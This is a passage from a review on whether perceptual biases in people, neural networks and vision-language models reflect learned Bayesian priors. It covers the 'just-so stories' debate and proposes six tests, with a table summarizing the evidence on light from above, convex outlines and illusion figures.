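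The way an experimenter collects answers can also introduce bias. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* reports that when people judged their direction of travel from a moving pattern, their errors depended on the range of directions they could choose from. A prior for moving straight ahead should pull every estimate towards the centre, so it could not explain why some errors went outward. The study's explanation includes a separate step in which people convert what they perceive into an answer on the available scale. If a vision-language model's estimate of a slant changes when the permitted answers run from 0° to 90° instead of from 0° to 45°, part of its bias probably comes from a similar step.

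Preferred words have a similar effect, as the example of the model that favours "bump" showed.

Finally, illusion figures are often unlike anything in the training images, so a network's output for them may reflect how it extrapolates rather than a prior it has learned. For instance, Corney and Lotto's networks gave some patches a reflectance that was impossible in the world they were trained on. Placing the illusion in a scene that resembles the training images would reduce this problem.

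### Can a Bayesian explanation fit any bias?

A Bayesian account might explain almost anything, because researchers can adjust its priors, likelihoods and loss functions. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that psychologists often choose these after seeing the data. They say that if the results had been different, the researchers would have built another Bayesian model and drawn the same conclusion.

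Bowers and Davis's main example from vision is the prior for slow motion. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that slow motion is more common. To fit the data more precisely, they also added a function that converts a pattern's contrast into perceived contrast. According to Bowers and Davis, they justified this function only by the better fit. Other researchers later found that people can overestimate high speeds at low contrast, the opposite of what the model predicts. Two defenders of the Bayesian account replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit such results.

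The loss function, which specifies how bad each outcome is, can be just as flexible. Football goalkeepers usually dive before a penalty kick, although they would save more shots if they waited to see where the ball was going. One team of researchers argued that this is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

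*How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) replies that the objection confuses a framework with the models built in it. Nobody can refute Bayesian modelling as a whole, just as nobody can refute the general idea that thought arises from networks of simple units. But a specific model with a stated prior makes predictions that can fail. Researchers can also measure a prior independently. One study collected real-world frequencies, then used them to predict people's judgements.

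Wei and Stocker use efficient coding to derive both the prior and the shape of the likelihood from how often each value occurs, so a modeller who has measured those frequencies can't adjust one without affecting the other. The modeller still has some freedom, because the best code in Park and Pillow's *Bayesian efficient coding* (2026) also depends on the encoding model, the limit on capacity and the loss function, all of which the modeller has to specify.

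In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis reply to Griffiths and colleagues. They accept that other kinds of model also have free parameters, but maintain that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior because a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well. A later paper, *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, partly supports them. It confirms that different combinations of prior and likelihood can give indistinguishable results, although the reconstructed components were fairly robust in a speed task with a slow-motion prior. That result applies to observers that combine a prior with a measurement, and it doesn't establish whether an observer such as MotionNet, which learned its bias in another way, is one of them.

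The objection is strong when someone infers a prior from one bias in a commercial model, but much weaker when researchers have counted the relevant scenes in a training set, predicted the bias from those counts and then tested the network.

The debate also concerns what it means to say that a system has a prior. Griffiths and colleagues say that most Bayesian models describe the problem a mind solves and its ideal solution, but don't specify the steps the mind takes. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose testing the stronger claim that the mind actually applies Bayes' rule, by comparing models that explicitly apply the rule with models that do not. For example, an observer could compute the probability that a stripe tilts to the left, or could compare the strength of the evidence with a threshold. The two methods can give identical answers in a simple experiment,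 so Xue and Rahnev suggest using 64 conditions, which combine four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. In tests of how confident people are in their perceptual decisions, the models without Bayes' rule have fitted better.

A network can therefore have a prior in the weaker sense without storing a probability anywhere, but its answers must change as they would if it were combining a prior with the evidence in each image.

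### Six tests

A bias that comes from a prior should grow as the evidence weakens. In the two-system example, adding noise to the picture increased the weight on the prior from 0.2 to 0.56 in one system and to 0.33 in the other. Any system that guesses when the evidence is weak will also pass this test, including a vision-language model that defaults to a particular word. The experimenter therefore has to reverse the picture as well.

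The bias should also weaken gradually as contrary cues get stronger. Suppose a model's prior odds for light from above are 4 to 1. A shadow that is twice as probable under light from below as under light from above should reduce the odds to 2 to 1, and one that is eight times as probable should reduce them to 1 to 2. The probability of light from above would fall from 80% to 67% with the first shadow, or to 33% with the second. If the model's answer stays the same however strong the contrary evidence is, it is more likely to come from recall or a fixed habit.

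If the model has learned something general about the world, the bias should appear across tasks. But a bias that appears in only one task could still reflect a prior that the system uses only for that task. Even people's biases are not consistent across tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues found that people assume different light directions when judging shape and lightness. They also cite an experiment in which the perceived direction of gravity affected the light direction people assumed when they judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd one out.

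Retraining gives stronger evidence. If the bias comes from a learned prior, it should shift with the training distribution by an amount researchers can predict. They need to change only how often each kind of scene occurs, because changing the images in other ways can also alter the likelihood. MotionNet's bias persisted when fast motion became more common in its training data, which counts against a slow-motion prior.

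An intervention inside the network should weaken the bias without damaging the network's use of clear evidence. Removing a prior should divide the odds of the favoured answer by the same factor for every image. If the prior odds are 4 to 1, removing them lowers the probability of that answer from 80% to 50% for a fully ambiguous image, but only from 99.98% to 99.90% for an image whose evidence favours the same answer by 1,000 to 1. If accuracy on clear images collapses, the intervention has probably disabled something more general. Arnold and Gröbner measured how close BEiT's predicted probabilities were to each of two ideal completions, which can reveal a partial shift even when the completed picture looks the same. Adding clear images to such an experiment would show how specific the effect is.

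Finally, the prior should predict errors on ordinary images. A network that assumes overhead light should make more mistakes about shape in photographs of surfaces lit from below. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that a preference for convex shapes could do harm in medical imaging, where a small notch may affect a diagnosis. If they are right, a network with this preference should miss notches more often than bulges of the same size.

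The table compares the published evidence on overhead light, convex outlines and famous illusion figures shown to vision-language models:

| Test | Light from above | Convex outlines | Famous figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as evidence weakens | No direct test | No direct test | Varies; GPT-5's answers hardly depended on the size of the change |
| Gives way to contrary cues | No direct test | Partly; symmetry outweighed it in one network | Often not; many models repeated the familiar answer |
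| Appears across tasks | Signs in search and depth estimation, but in different models | Signs in probes and in completion | Varies with the figure and the question |
| Moves with the training distribution | Yes, in one small network and on one picture | No direct test | No direct test |
| Changes under intervention | No direct test | Yes, in BEiT, but perhaps not specific to convexity | No direct test |
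| Predicts errors on ordinary images | Only a few pictures | No direct test | Partly; models also gave familiar answers about altered animals and logos |

Each column combines results from different models, so several positive results in a column would not show that any one model had learned a prior. The network that Han and colleagues trained mostly on overhead light is a good candidate for the complete set of tests. Researchers know how often each kind of light occurred in its training images, and the network is small enough to retrain many times. They could test it on rotated and noisy versions of the same ambiguous shapes, add cast shadows to another set of training and test images, and look for a part of the network whose removal shifts the odds equally for every shape.
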